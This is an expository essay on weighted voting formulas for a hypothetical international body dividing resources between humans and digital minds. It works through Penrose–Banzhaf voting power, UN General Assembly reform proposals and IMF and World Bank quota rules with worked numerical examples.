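# Weighted voting formulas for a body that allocates resources on behalf of humanity

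## What the body would decide, and how weighted voting works

Under weighted voting, some members of a body cast more votes than others. Shareholders usually get one vote per share. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, a government's votes depend mainly on the size of its economy. The United Nations General Assembly, by contrast, gives each state one vote. In the Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, most proposals need a double majority, meaning the support of enough states representing enough of the Union's population. Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, argued in 1946 that a state's influence should grow with the square root of its population.

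If computers came to host minds whose interests count morally, humans would have to decide how to share the world's resources with them. States would probably make that decision, since they already negotiate on behalf of their citizens. They would do so in a hypothetical institution, called the allocation body here. Its members would be states, and a formula would set how much each state's vote counted. Whether any of the four formulas would represent eight billion people fairly depends partly on what the body would have to decide and partly on the arithmetic of weighted voting, which surprises most people at first.

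### Digital minds and their claims

A digital mind is a computer-based mind that may have morally important interests. Examples would be an AI system with its own experiences and desires, or a detailed emulation of a human brain. Nobody knows whether any digital minds exist. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, allowed that a few might exist already, "to a very limited extent". MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that science has no settled criteria for consciousness even in living creatures, so developers will probably build vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they are sentient.

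Asking AI systems whether they are sentient will not help much. A company that sells AI companions profits from products that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. A developer who wants to avoid awkward questions can train a system to deny that it is sentient, or to say it prefers to serve people. Consciousness may not be the deciding factor either, since on some accounts a being can matter morally without it.

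Digital minds would also be hard to count, which is a problem for any voting formula based on the number of individuals. Software can branch into diverging copies, and engineers can restore a system from stored files after switching it off. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how to add up the interests of thousands of nearly identical instances.

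If digital minds have interests, their claims on resources could be enormous, because of how quickly they can be copied and how little they might cost to support, more than any exotic psychology. A developer can copy a program as fast as the hardware allows, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of one lifetime. Each copy might also live cheaply, since it needs no housing, food or medicine and the price of computing hardware has fallen enormously. In a hypothetical case from Shulman and Bostrom, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds going for a year, which makes 120 months of life against one. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*. Copying and cheap living are two of the nine routes they list to becoming one, along with others such as faster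 thinking (thousands of subjective years in one calendar year) and pleasures beyond anything a human brain can produce. On a simple utilitarian view, where only total well-being matters, everything should go to the super-beneficiaries, even if humanity died out. Most ethical theories don't lead to that conclusion, but even one that requires only equal treatment of equal need would grant digital minds a great deal.

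### Two decisions

The allocation body would face two questions, which a single vote could easily conflate. The first is what fraction of resources goes to humans as a group and what fraction to digital minds as a group (the human–digital split). The second is how humans divide their portion, the human share, among themselves.

Copying is the main reason to keep them apart. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that governments might introduce if AI took over most human work. If digital minds also qualified, an equal payment per mind would have to shrink as copies multiplied, first below what a human needs to survive and then towards what a digital mind needs. Paying for equal benefit would not protect humans either, because money that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind a year, and the fund would go to whoever can live on the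 least. Under either rule, the number of copies would determine how much humans receive.

If states fix the split between humans and digital minds beforehand, making more copies no longer increases the digital share. A billion new copies would reduce what each digital mind receives and leave the human share unchanged. This would mean unequal treatment, since digital minds with the same needs and moral status as humans could end up with far less each. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that humans can escape the problem of copying without some mixture of such inequality and limits on how many copies anyone may make.

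States would also bring different interests to the two questions. Every human would have a selfish reason to want a larger human share, though some would give up part of it out of conviction. When that share is divided among states, one state's gain is another's loss. A state's share of everything is the human share multiplied by the state's portion of it. A state that gets 1% of a human share of 10% receives 0.1% of everything, while a state that gets 3% of a human share of only 5% receives 0.15%. So a government that wanted more for digital minds could win other states' support by offering them a larger portion of a smaller human share, and the humans in the states left out would receive less. Whether such a deal could pass depends on the voting formula.

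The pool of resources could be far larger than today's economy. Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to bring energy and materials elsewhere in the Solar System, and later other stars, within reach. They worry that whoever arrives first will keep what they take, because other star systems look easier to defend than to attack. The first allocation of those systems might last indefinitely, so MacAskill and Moorhouse want international agreement well before any race begins. Shulman and Bostrom regard even a human share of 0.01% as a fortune because the pool could be this large.

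### The nearest proposal so far

In January 2026 William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, published a short note, *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up technological development on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with the resulting problems arriving over a few months or years. Although he presents the note as work in progress from research he does not plan to continue, it is still the closest written proposal to a body that allocates resources on behalf of humanity.

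Under the plan, a panel of experts would announce that the explosion was beginning, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. The United States would have promised in advance to respond by pausing frontier AI development for one month and hosting a convention during the pause. Any other country could send delegates if it also verifiably paused and refrained from aggression, such as stealing model weights (the files that make up a trained AI system). The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers.

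Two items on MacAskill's agenda match the allocation body's work. One is the governance of newly valuable resources in space and on Earth, such as deuterium from the oceans for fusion power and sea surface for solar farms. The other is what rights, if any, digital beings have. He prefers a single convention to a separate one on each subject, because the issues will reach politicians at about the same time and a treaty on one may interfere with a treaty on another.

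Other countries would attend to "provide input", but MacAskill writes that the United States would probably still make the final decisions "for political feasibility reasons". He compares this with the founding of the United Nations, when countries earned membership partly by joining the war against the Axis powers and the United States wrote almost the whole charter. He considers giving other countries more power "on the table", but thinks it is so much less feasible that he does not recommend pushing for it.

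He calls the precise details crucial but does not say whether delegates would vote at all, whether a treaty text would need unanimity or some majority, how India's influence would compare with Iceland's, or who would speak for people whose governments had refused to pause. He also raises an objection to his own plan, that the United States might soon be too powerful for any treaty to bind it. He replies that it might keep its word anyway, or that the treaties could include guarantees, such as moving further AI development into an international collaboration. According to the summary in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the convention may be feasible if countries can agree fast enough, but it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

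MacAskill comes closer to a formula when he writes about a different institution, a multinational project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), he and Rose Hadshar recommend giving countries different numbers of votes that stay fixed over time. They reject one vote per country because it would give citizens of small states far more influence per head, and one vote per person because a country could then seize power by growing its population, including its digital citizens. They admit that these two aims conflict, because fixed weights that fit today's populations could become badly disproportionate later.

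### Weights, thresholds and delegates

A member's voting weight is the number of votes it casts, which writers usually express as a share of all votes. The threshold is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. Many papers call the threshold the "quota", which is confusing here because the IMF uses that word for a member's subscription to the Fund.

Under any of the four formulas, citizens would decide within each state, usually by electing a government, and one delegate per state would then cast that state's whole weight in the allocation body. This is two-tier voting. Słomczyński and Życzkowski call it indirect voting in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, a mathematical study of the European Council of Ministers.

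Two-tier voting loses information about how divided each state is, because a delegate from a state that splits 51 to 49 casts the same vote as a delegate from a unanimous one. Suppose three states have equal populations and equal weights, and a proposal is favoured by 51% of citizens in two of them and by nobody in the third. It passes by two votes to one with the support of 34% of the people. A citizen's influence on the result therefore depends on the chance of swaying the vote at home and the chance that the home state sways the common body. Penrose's square-root rule comes from multiplying these two chances.

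### Voting power

A member with twice the votes of another does not necessarily have twice the say. As Słomczyński and Życzkowski remark, a shareholder with 51% of a company's stock has 51% of the votes but 100% of the power if the shareholders' meeting decides by simple majority. The other shareholders' votes cannot change the outcome.

MacAskill proposes the same structure for an AGI project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He gives the United States 52% of the votes and the eight other founding members 15% between them, and leaves the rest for other countries and later investors. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States would settle them alone. MacAskill acknowledges this and defends it as a way to make the project acceptable to Washington. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, need two-thirds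 of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The same 52% would let the United States block any of these, because everyone else together has only 48%, but it would need allies to pass one.

Penrose proposed a way to measure voting power in 1946, in a paper about how the UN General Assembly might distribute its votes, and the American attorney John Banzhaf independently arrived at a similar analysis in 1965. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a member's voting power is the probability that its vote would decide the outcome if every other member voted yes or no by tossing a coin.

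To calculate a state's voting power, one lists every possible coalition, meaning a group of members who vote yes. A body with M members has 2^M coalitions, including the empty one, and a coalition wins if its votes reach the threshold. One then counts the winning coalitions that would lose without the state and divides by 2^(M−1), the number of ways the other members can vote. If W is the number of winning coalitions and w is the number of those that include the state, the count equals 2w − W. This is because the other W − w coalitions win without the state and would still win if it joined, so W − w of the w coalitions that include the state don't need it.

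Suppose three states, A, B and C, have 4, 4 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 5 of the 9 to pass. Four of the eight possible coalitions win: A with B (8 votes), A with C (5), B with C (5), and all three together (9). If A and B both vote yes, the proposal passes whatever C does, and if both vote no, it fails. C decides only when A and B disagree, which happens in two of the four cases, so its voting power is one half. A and B have the same power, because each of them also decides only when the other two states disagree. The shortcut gives the same count of two deciding cases, since each state belongs to three of the four winning coalitions, and 2 × 3 − 4 = 2. C has 11% of the votes but as much power as A or B, which have 44% each, because any two states can pass a proposal and no single state can.

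A small change in the threshold ends this equality. At 6 votes, a proposal passes only if both A and B support it, and C's vote makes no difference. C's power drops to zero, while A and B each keep a power of one half. At 9 votes, which is unanimity, the three have equal power again, but each member's vote is decisive in only one case out of four.

Something close to the second situation occurred in the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, which began work in 1958 with six members. In its Council, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had 6% of the votes, a large share for a country of about 300,000 people, but it could never change an outcome. Its single vote could matter only if the other members' yes votes totaled exactly 11, which was impossible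 because each of them had an even number of votes.

Of the 64 possible coalitions, 14 win. The three large states reach 12 votes by themselves, so they win with any combination of the small states or none, which accounts for eight. Two large states reach 12 only if Belgium and the Netherlands both join them. There are three such pairs, each with or without Luxembourg, which accounts for the other six. The last column shows each state's power divided by the sum for all six, which makes the states easier to compare.

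| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Decisive cases, out of 32 | Voting power | Share of all power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 10 | 31.3% | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 6 | 18.8% | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

This rule covered only decisions on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. For other decisions, the founding treaty also required at least four states in favour. Luxembourg's vote could then matter in one of the 32 possible combinations of the other five states' votes, when the three large states voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no.

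A government with no voting power, like Luxembourg's in 1958, might not notice, because it would still often be on the winning side by luck. Penrose showed that if every state votes by coin toss, a state with voting power B is on the winning side with probability (1 + B)/2. In 1958 that probability was about 66% for France and 50% for Luxembourg.

The measure assumes that members vote as if by coin toss, but real governments have allies, rivals and standing commitments. Słomczyński and Życzkowski state explicitly that the measure is normative, meaning that it describes the power the rules give each member, whereas actual power depends on how opinion in the body divides and changes from one vote to the next. Judging the rules alone has some merit for a body whose disputes nobody can yet predict, but the coin-toss figures would mislead if its members formed stable blocs over digital minds.

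Voting power is also harder to calculate for larger bodies, because they have more possible coalitions. A council of 25 states has more than 33 million and one of 27 has 134 million, which a computer can still check one by one. The 193 members of the United Nations could form about 10^58, so anyone calculating voting power for a world body has to estimate it from a random sample of coalitions or use an algebraic method that avoids listing them all. Designing an allocation body would be harder still, because the designers would start from the power they wanted each state to have and look for weights and a threshold that produced it. Słomczyński and Życzkowski call this the inverse problem, and no general method solves it directly.

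## One state, one vote, and proposals to weight votes in the United Nations

The General Assembly uses the simplest of the four formulas. Article 18 of the UN Charter gives each member one vote. Ordinary matters need a simple majority of the members present and voting, while "important questions" need two-thirds. These questions include recommendations on peace and security, the admission and expulsion of members, elections to the Security Council, and the budget.

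### The case for equal votes

Defenders of the rule start from sovereign equality, the legal principle that no state ranks above another, however large or rich. According to the Guide to Humanitarian Law's *General Assembly*, equal votes also follow from the equal rights of all peoples. If half a million people have as much right to govern themselves as a billion do, a voting rule that gave their state almost no weight would let the large countries decide its affairs. In *The General Assembly*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff (2020) propose replacing the rule, but they concede that small and unusual states can raise points that a majority overlooks, and that numbers alone can't capture how much nations differ in culture and experience.

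The rule is also easy to run. Nobody has to conduct a census, choose between measures of wealth or revise the weights every few years, and no government can gain votes by inflating its statistics. This was a serious advantage around 1960, when the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn designed a world legislature and found that comparable figures for national income barely existed in much of the world.

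Lopez-Claros and colleagues suspect that the great powers of 1945 were happy to give every state one vote because this left the General Assembly too weak to challenge the Security Council, where those powers held vetoes.

Members' populations also differed much less then. In *Revitalizing the United Nations* (2004), the political geographer Joseph Schwartzberg put the ratio between the most and least populous members, China and Luxembourg, at 1,770 to 1 in 1946. By 2002 it was 122,000 to 1. Today it is about 158,000 to 1, based on the 2026 estimates in Worldometer's *Population by country*, which give India 1.48 billion people and Tuvalu 9,362.

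### How few people can stop or pass a resolution

The standard objection to one state, one vote is that states with a small share of the world's population can block a resolution that needs a two-thirds majority. In a 2017 article for WFM Canada, a branch of the World Federalist Movement, Schwartzberg calculated that the 65 least populous members, with 1% of the world's people, could do this. If all 193 members vote, a resolution needs 129 votes to reach two-thirds, and 65 votes against leave it with 128.

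His figure still holds. According to Worldometer, the 65 smallest members, from Tuvalu up to Eritrea, have 78 million people in total, fewer than Germany. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, gives a world total of 8.30 billion, so these states have 0.94% of the world's population and a blocking minority of the votes. When some members stay away or abstain, fewer states are needed to block, for example 52 if only 153 vote.

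Small states could in theory pass resolutions too. The 129 least populous members have 727 million people, or 8.8% of the total, about half the population of India. Small members also pay little towards the decisions. Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that in the 2019 to 2021 budget period, the 129 members with the lowest assessments together paid 1.6% of the UN's regular budget, less than Spain paid alone.

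Schwartzberg admits that these are worst cases, since small states seldom vote together and Liechtenstein has little in common with Kiribati, but he argues that there are so many small members that some unrepresentative group of them can usually prevail. He also argues that the rule invites corruption, because a powerful government can buy or bully a dozen tiny states more easily than one large one, though he says it would be hard to establish how often this has changed a result.

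Equal votes give states equal voting power, but the two-thirds threshold makes that power very small. If all members vote and a simple majority is enough, a state's vote is decisive when exactly 96 of the other 192 vote yes. If each state voted by coin toss, this would happen about 6% of the time. With a two-thirds threshold, exactly 128 of the others must vote yes, which would happen about once in 865,000 votes. Real governments agree far more often than coin tosses would, and the Assembly adopts many resolutions by consensus. Still, a state under this rule has much more opportunity to help block a decision than to cast the deciding vote for it.

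### Why the usual reply fails for an allocation body

Supporters of the present rule can reply that none of this does much harm, because the Assembly's resolutions are mostly recommendations. By 2018 it had passed more than 18,000, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues think the vast majority had no practical effect. Some, like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, shaped later treaties because they persuaded people, and a country's size matters less for persuasion. On this view, equal votes give small states a hearing in a forum that can't force anyone to act.

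The Assembly can impose an obligation on members when it divides up the UN's expenses, an exception set out in Article 17 of the Charter, which says the members shall bear these expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly". Equal voting on the budget caused trouble with the largest payer, the United States. Schwartzberg recounts how members of the US Congress complained that their country paid 25% of the regular budget and had one vote, the same as countries that paid 0.001%. The American share came down to 22%.

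An allocation body would face the same problem as the UN budget, on a far larger scale. If its decisions about the human–digital split were only recommendations, a government or company that already controlled the resources could ignore them. If its decisions were binding, 65 governments representing 1% of humanity could block any allocation. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that whoever reaches new resources first will probably keep them, a blocked vote would favor whoever got there first.

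The power to pass decisions would be even more dangerous, because a vote on dividing resources gives small states a common interest, which they usually lack. Suppose that humans would otherwise receive 10% of all resources, divided among states in proportion to population. The 129 least populous states would together get 8.8% of that, or 0.88% of everything. A proposal could cut the human share to 2% and give all of it to these 129 states. They would have exactly enough votes to pass it and would more than double what they received, while the other 91% of humanity would get nothing. A founding treaty could forbid allocations that leave anyone out entirely, but states could still make milder versions of the same bargain.

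### Schwartzberg's formula

Schwartzberg, who taught at the University of Minnesota and described himself as a citizen of the world, worked for several decades on a compromise between equal votes and votes by size. He wanted the Assembly to make binding law on a limited set of subjects, and thought that no major state would allow this until the votes bore some relation to power outside the building. Voting by population alone would hand too much to a few populous countries, some of them undemocratic, and rich countries would refuse it. Voting by wealth alone would be unacceptable to nearly everyone else. So he averaged three shares:

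W = (P + C + M) / 3

W is the state's voting weight as a percentage of all votes. P is its population as a percentage of the population of all members. C is its payments to the UN's regular budget over the previous few years, as a percentage of all members' payments. M is its share of the membership, which is 100 divided by the number of members. This is the same for every state, and was 0.524% when the UN had 191 members.

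For the United States in 2004, P was 4.672%, C was 22% and M was 0.524%. The average of the three gives it a weight of 9.065%, about 17 times its weight under the existing rule. For the smallest states, P and C are practically zero, so their weight is a third of M, or 0.175%. The largest weight is about 52 times the smallest.

Only 33 members would have gained from the change, but they had 79% of the population and paid 92% of the budget. The other 158 members, with 21% of the people, would have lost voting share but kept 38% of the votes, enough to block a two-thirds majority if they all voted together. Schwartzberg considered this a fair concession in return for their consent. He also calculated that neither the rich countries, with 41% of the weighted votes, nor the developing countries of the Group of 77, with 52%, could reach two-thirds alone, so they would have to bargain.

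He added two safeguards for binding decisions. The states in favour would have to represent a majority of the population as well as cast two-thirds of the weighted votes, and the subject would have to be on an agreed list. He took possible subjects from Paul Szasz, a longtime UN lawyer, whose suggestions included outer space, the high seas and Antarctica, all of which an allocation body would have to deal with.

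### GDP instead of contributions

Lopez-Claros and colleagues updated the formula for 193 members and redefined C as a state's share of world GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year. They averaged two measures of GDP. One converts each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates. The other uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in a poor country. In India in 2017, for example, average income was $1,976 at the market rate and $7,194 after the adjustment. The researchers hoped that averaging the two would reassure developing countries that the formula wasn't biased against them.

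Their annex, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, gives the weights of all 193 members. The table below compares five of these weights, in percent, with those that result from actual budget assessments for 2019 to 2021.

| Member | Population share | GDP share | Membership share | Weight using GDP | Weight using contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.515 | 16.947 | 0.518 | 11.993 | 10.346 |
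| United States | 4.350 | 19.981 | 0.518 | 8.283 | 8.956 |
| India | 17.885 | 5.404 | 0.518 | 7.936 | 6.412 |
| Japan | 1.693 | 5.238 | 0.518 | 2.483 | 3.592 |
| Tuvalu | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.518 | 0.173 | 0.173 |

Using GDP instead of contributions gives India a quarter more votes and Japan nearly a third fewer, although the paper calls the difference between the two measures "purely semantic". India had 5.4% of world GDP by the paper's measure but paid 0.8% of the UN budget, partly because the UN gives poorer countries a discount. Using GDP also removes an incentive that Schwartzberg cared about. He counted only money that a government had actually paid, so one that fell behind on its dues would lose votes.

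Under the GDP version, the 65 least populous states would hold about 12% of the votes, down from 34% now, and could no longer block a decision without rich allies. If the United States, Japan, Germany and ten other wealthy countries joined them, the coalition would have just over a third of the votes and about 13% of the world's people. A small minority of humanity could therefore still block a decision, though it would have to be much larger than under equal votes.

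### What the economic term does

Lopez-Claros and colleagues acknowledge that giving the rich a bigger say because they have more money could be called "fundamentally unjust". States could not literally buy votes under either version, since the Assembly decides what each state must pay. But if two countries had equal populations, the richer one would have more voting weight, and the difference could be large. The budget term accounts for over four-fifths of the American weight in Schwartzberg's original calculation.

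He defended that term on tactical grounds, since wealthy countries would have no reason to accept the reform without it, and he hoped to reduce its importance later. After about fifteen years the formula might become (2P + 2C + M)/5, and after another fifteen (3P + 2C + M)/6, so that population counted most. But with his 2004 figures, the last version raises the American weight from 9.1% to 9.8% and China's from 7.7% to 11.1%, while the weight of the smallest states falls by half because membership counts for less.

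If a body that allocates resources ties votes to GDP, a country that receives a generous allocation grows richer and has more votes at the next allocation. Lopez-Claros and colleagues raise a related concern about incentives, since a government gains votes when its population and economy outgrow the world average and loses them if it steadies its population or puts the environment ahead of growth. They would keep the formula only until better measures of human welfare exist.

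### Why thirds?

No principle implies that population (P), money (C) and membership (M) should each count for exactly one third. Schwartzberg argued that each term would appeal to different countries, with poor and populous ones favoring P, rich ones C, and small ones M. In the 2017 article he wrote that the possible formulas were "virtually endless" and predicted "much bickering" before any agreement. This makes equal thirds a plausible result of negotiation, but it doesn't show that they are fair.

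The membership term gives Tuvalu a weight of 0.173%, which is what a country of 14 million people would have if only population counted. Each of Tuvalu's citizens would have about 3,400 times the voting weight of an Indian citizen, compared with 158,000 times under the present rule. Lopez-Claros and colleagues had misgivings about the term and compared it with the United States Senate, where a citizen of Wyoming has roughly 70 times the weight of a Californian. But they kept the term, mainly to persuade small states to give up equal votes.

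Membership votes also reward countries for splitting up. Czechoslovakia had one vote in the Assembly until it became two countries in 1993, and its people have had two since. The averaged formula cuts this bonus to a third of its present size. Schwartzberg saw that countries would also lose votes by merging, since a united Europe would lose more than twenty membership shares. He suggested letting countries that unite keep their separate votes for fifteen years.

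Clark and Sohn had based votes on population alone, rather than money or membership, with heavy compression (an adjustment that narrows the gap between large and small countries). They sorted countries into population bands and gave every country in a band the same number of representatives. The four most populous got 30 each in a chamber of 568, and every state got at least one. In Lopez-Claros and colleagues' updated version, China, India and the United States each have 5.3% of the representatives.

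Bands are easy to understand, but they create odd jumps at the boundaries. Germany, with just over 80 million people, would have twice the votes of Britain, with just under 70 million, because one boundary lies at 70 million. Indonesia has 288 million people and would roughly double its votes on reaching 300 million. Schwartzberg wanted a small change in a country's circumstances to change its votes only slightly, and an average of three shares does that.

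### Getting it adopted

The Charter gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the members must vote for an amendment and two-thirds must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States). Under the GDP version of the formula, 33 members would gain weight and 160 would lose it. An amendment needs 129 votes, so even if every gainer supported it, 96 governments would have to vote to reduce their own weight.

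Schwartzberg thought they might, because "38% of something" would be worth more to them than 83% of an Assembly that nobody had to obey. This is a reasonable argument for small states that expect to be on the winning side fairly often, but a state that mainly wants to avoid being bound is safer with a powerless Assembly. The Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* (2021), which is sympathetic to the reform, places it "over the horizon", well beyond what governments would currently accept.

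By 2017 Schwartzberg was looking for a way to avoid the amendment. He proposed that the Assembly pass a resolution allowing it to declare some later resolutions "binding and enforceable" when the Security Council couldn't or wouldn't act. Each binding resolution would need the usual two-thirds of members, the support of states with at least half the world's population, and approval under his weighted formula. He maintained that this required no change to the Charter. That is doubtful, because Article 10 gives the Assembly the power to make recommendations, and it is hard to see how the Assembly could use that power to grant itself more. The scheme would also keep the two-thirds requirement, so the 65 smallest states could still block any binding resolution.

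An allocation body with its own treaty would not need to amend the Charter. Its founders could weight votes from the start, as governments did in 1944 when they agreed to create the IMF and the World Bank. They would still have to persuade small states, which already have an equal vote in the General Assembly, to join, since a body that left them out could hardly claim to speak for all humans.

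## Votes by economic weight at the IMF and the World Bank

In July 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the IMF and the World Bank, where countries that contributed more money would have more votes. The IMF lends to governments that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank lends to poorer countries for development. Each now has about 190 members, nearly as many as the United Nations, and both have used weighted voting for about eighty years.

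At the IMF, a member's votes depend mostly on its quota, or subscription. The quota also sets how much money the member must provide, how much it can normally borrow, and its share of any new special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that the Fund creates and also uses as its unit of account. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) note in *A Challenging Imperative*, a Boston University study of reform options, that these roles sometimes conflict.

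Issuing special drawing rights (SDRs) is the Fund activity most similar to the allocation body's work. In August 2021 the Fund created SDRs worth about $650 billion and distributed them to members in proportion to their quotas. The United States received about 17% of them, and low-income countries together received about 3%.

### The 2008 formula

The Fund's members agreed on the present quota formula in 2008. It starts from each country's share of the world total in four quantities:

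- GDP counts for 50%. The figure is a blend of 60% GDP at market exchange rates and 40% GDP at purchasing power parity, averaged over three years.
- Openness counts for 30%. This is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world for goods, services, income and transfers, averaged over five years.
- Variability counts for 15%. It measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows swing around their trend, as a rough guide to how likely the country is to need a loan.
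- Reserves count for 5%. These are the government's holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets, which indicate how much it could afford to contribute.

The weighted sum is then raised to the power 0.95:

Calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The exponent, slightly below one, compresses the shares by shrinking large ones proportionally more than small ones. The results no longer add up to 100, so the last step is to rescale them to that total.

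The table applies the formula to an invented world of three countries. All figures are percentages of the world total.

| Economy | GDP, market rates | GDP, purchasing power | GDP blend | Openness | Variability | Reserves | Weighted sum | Calculated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, rich | 60 | 45 | 54 | 45 | 45 | 20 | 48.25 | 47.5 |
| Large, poorer | 30 | 45 | 36 | 25 | 35 | 70 | 34.25 | 34.3 |
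| Small, trades heavily | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 17.50 | 18.1 |

The small country has a tenth of the world's GDP but gets 18% of the calculated shares, mainly because of openness. Colodenco and colleagues object that this variable counts cross-border flows twice and so favors the advanced economies. A car part that crosses three borders adds its full value to the openness of several countries each time. Openness also includes trade between France and Germany but not trade between Texas and California.

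They also object to the blend's reliance on market exchange rates, which make poorer economies look smaller. If the formula used only purchasing power, the large poorer country in the example would account for 45% of GDP instead of 36%, and its weighted sum would rise by 4.5 points.

Compression barely matters in a world of three countries, but it matters more when members differ enormously in size. The exponent of 0.95 reduces a 2,000 to 1 ratio between two members' weighted sums to about 1,370 to 1. Colodenco and colleagues suggest two replacement formulas, both with GDP at 85%, more weight on purchasing power, and an exponent of about 0.9, which would reduce the same ratio to about 960 to 1.

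They chose these numbers partly to produce a result that the most powerful members would tolerate. They call a reform politically feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep enough votes to block major decisions and China doesn't get enough to do so.

The IMF's first quota formula was designed to produce quotas chosen in advance. Raymond Mikesell, an economist at the US Treasury, recalled decades later that his superior Harry Dexter White told him in 1943 that the United States should have a quota of about $2.9 billion and Britain about half that, with the Soviet Union and China next. Mikesell then tried combinations of economic data until one gave roughly those quotas.

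### From quotas to votes

The formula gives each member a calculated share, but governments bargain over the actual quotas. They normally apply the formula only to newly created quotas and leave existing ones unchanged, so an old imbalance shrinks slowly even when everyone follows the formula.

Each IMF member has one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of its quota, plus an equal share of the basic votes, which the Fund's Articles of Agreement (its founding treaty) set at 5.502% of all votes. Quotas total about 476 billion SDRs, which gives about 4.76 million votes. Basic votes add roughly 277,000, or about 1,450 for each of the 191 members.

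The United States has an IMF quota of 83 billion SDRs, so it casts about 830,000 quota votes and 1,450 basic votes, or 16.5% of the total. Tuvalu's quota of 2.5 million SDRs gives it 25 votes, and its basic votes bring it to about 1,475, or 0.03% of the total.

Basic votes used to matter more. In the 1940s every member had 250 basic votes, and together these made up about 11% of all votes. The number stayed at 250 while quotas grew, until basic votes were only about 2% of the total. A reform agreed in 2008 tripled them and fixed their share of the total so that it could not shrink again.

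According to Colodenco and colleagues, the advanced economies have 15% of the world's population and 60% of the votes at the IMF. Their share of world GDP has fallen from 65% in the 1980s to just over 40%. China has over 18% of world GDP and 6.08% of the votes, slightly less than Japan, which has 3.5% of world GDP and 6.14% of the votes. These GDP figures use purchasing power parity, which makes the gap between GDP shares and votes look wider than market exchange rates would. But China's gap is large on any measure, and the Fund's own formula, which gives more weight to market rates, would give China more than twice the votes it has.

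### Why 85% gives the United States a veto

Any change in IMF quotas needs 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.5%, which gives it a veto because all the other members together have only 83.5%. To pass a change, it still needs the support of members with another 68.5%.

Japan and China together have 12.2% of the votes, so they can also form a blocking minority with one more sizeable partner, such as Germany. Colodenco and colleagues count Europe as having a veto if its governments vote together.

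Both institutions originally required 80% of the votes to amend their founding treaties. The United States then had about a third of the votes, so it could block an amendment alone. As its share fell towards 20%, members raised the threshold to 85%, which preserved the American veto. The World Bank made this change in 1989.

Colodenco and colleagues calculate that the United States would have 13.99% of the votes and China 13.84% if members redistributed all existing quotas strictly by the 2008 formula. Neither could block a decision alone. Many of the poorest countries would also lose votes, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, because their economies have grown slowly. Most of the gain would go to China, so weighting votes more accurately by economic size would do little for most of the people the present weights underrepresent.

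The United States would keep its veto for some time under a more gradual reform. If the members increased quotas by 50% and shared out the new ones by the formula, two-thirds of each member's quota would follow the old distribution and one-third the calculated one. The United States would then have about 15.7% of the votes and China 8.7%. After a second such increase the United States would still have 15.1%, and it would drop below 15% only after a third. This might take decades, because the Fund reviews its quotas at least every five years and often leaves them unchanged.

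### The World Bank's Dynamic Formula

The World Bank uses shares instead of the IMF's quotas. In the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), the Bank's main lending arm, each member has one vote per share plus basic votes, which make up 5.55% of all votes and are divided equally among the 189 members.

Since 2016 the Bank has compared each member's shareholding with a benchmark called the Dynamic Formula. It is simpler than the IMF's formula because it leaves out openness, variability and reserves. The GDP blend counts for 80% and contributions to the International Development Association (IDA), the Bank's fund for the poorest countries, count for 20%. A compression factor is then applied, as at the IMF.

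The IDA term credits a government for donating money it won't get back, much as Schwartzberg wanted UN votes to reward the payment of dues. But the credit affects only the benchmark. A donor's actual votes stay the same until the members agree to issue new shares, which can take a long time. China recently pledged $1.5 billion to IDA and is now the fund's fifth-largest donor, according to *China's funding of development institutions up sharply* (The Business Times, October 2026), but its shareholding remains at about 6%, less than half of what the formula implies. The United States keeps its veto with about 16%.

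### Why the weights hardly move

The Bank's governors have required a review of shareholding every five years since 2010. The latest review found that 45 countries had fewer shares, and so fewer votes, than the formula gave them, and that the other 144 had more. The results appear in the *Report to Governors at the Spring Meetings on the 2025 Shareholding Review* (2026) by the Development Committee, a group of ministers who advise the governors of the Bank and the Fund.

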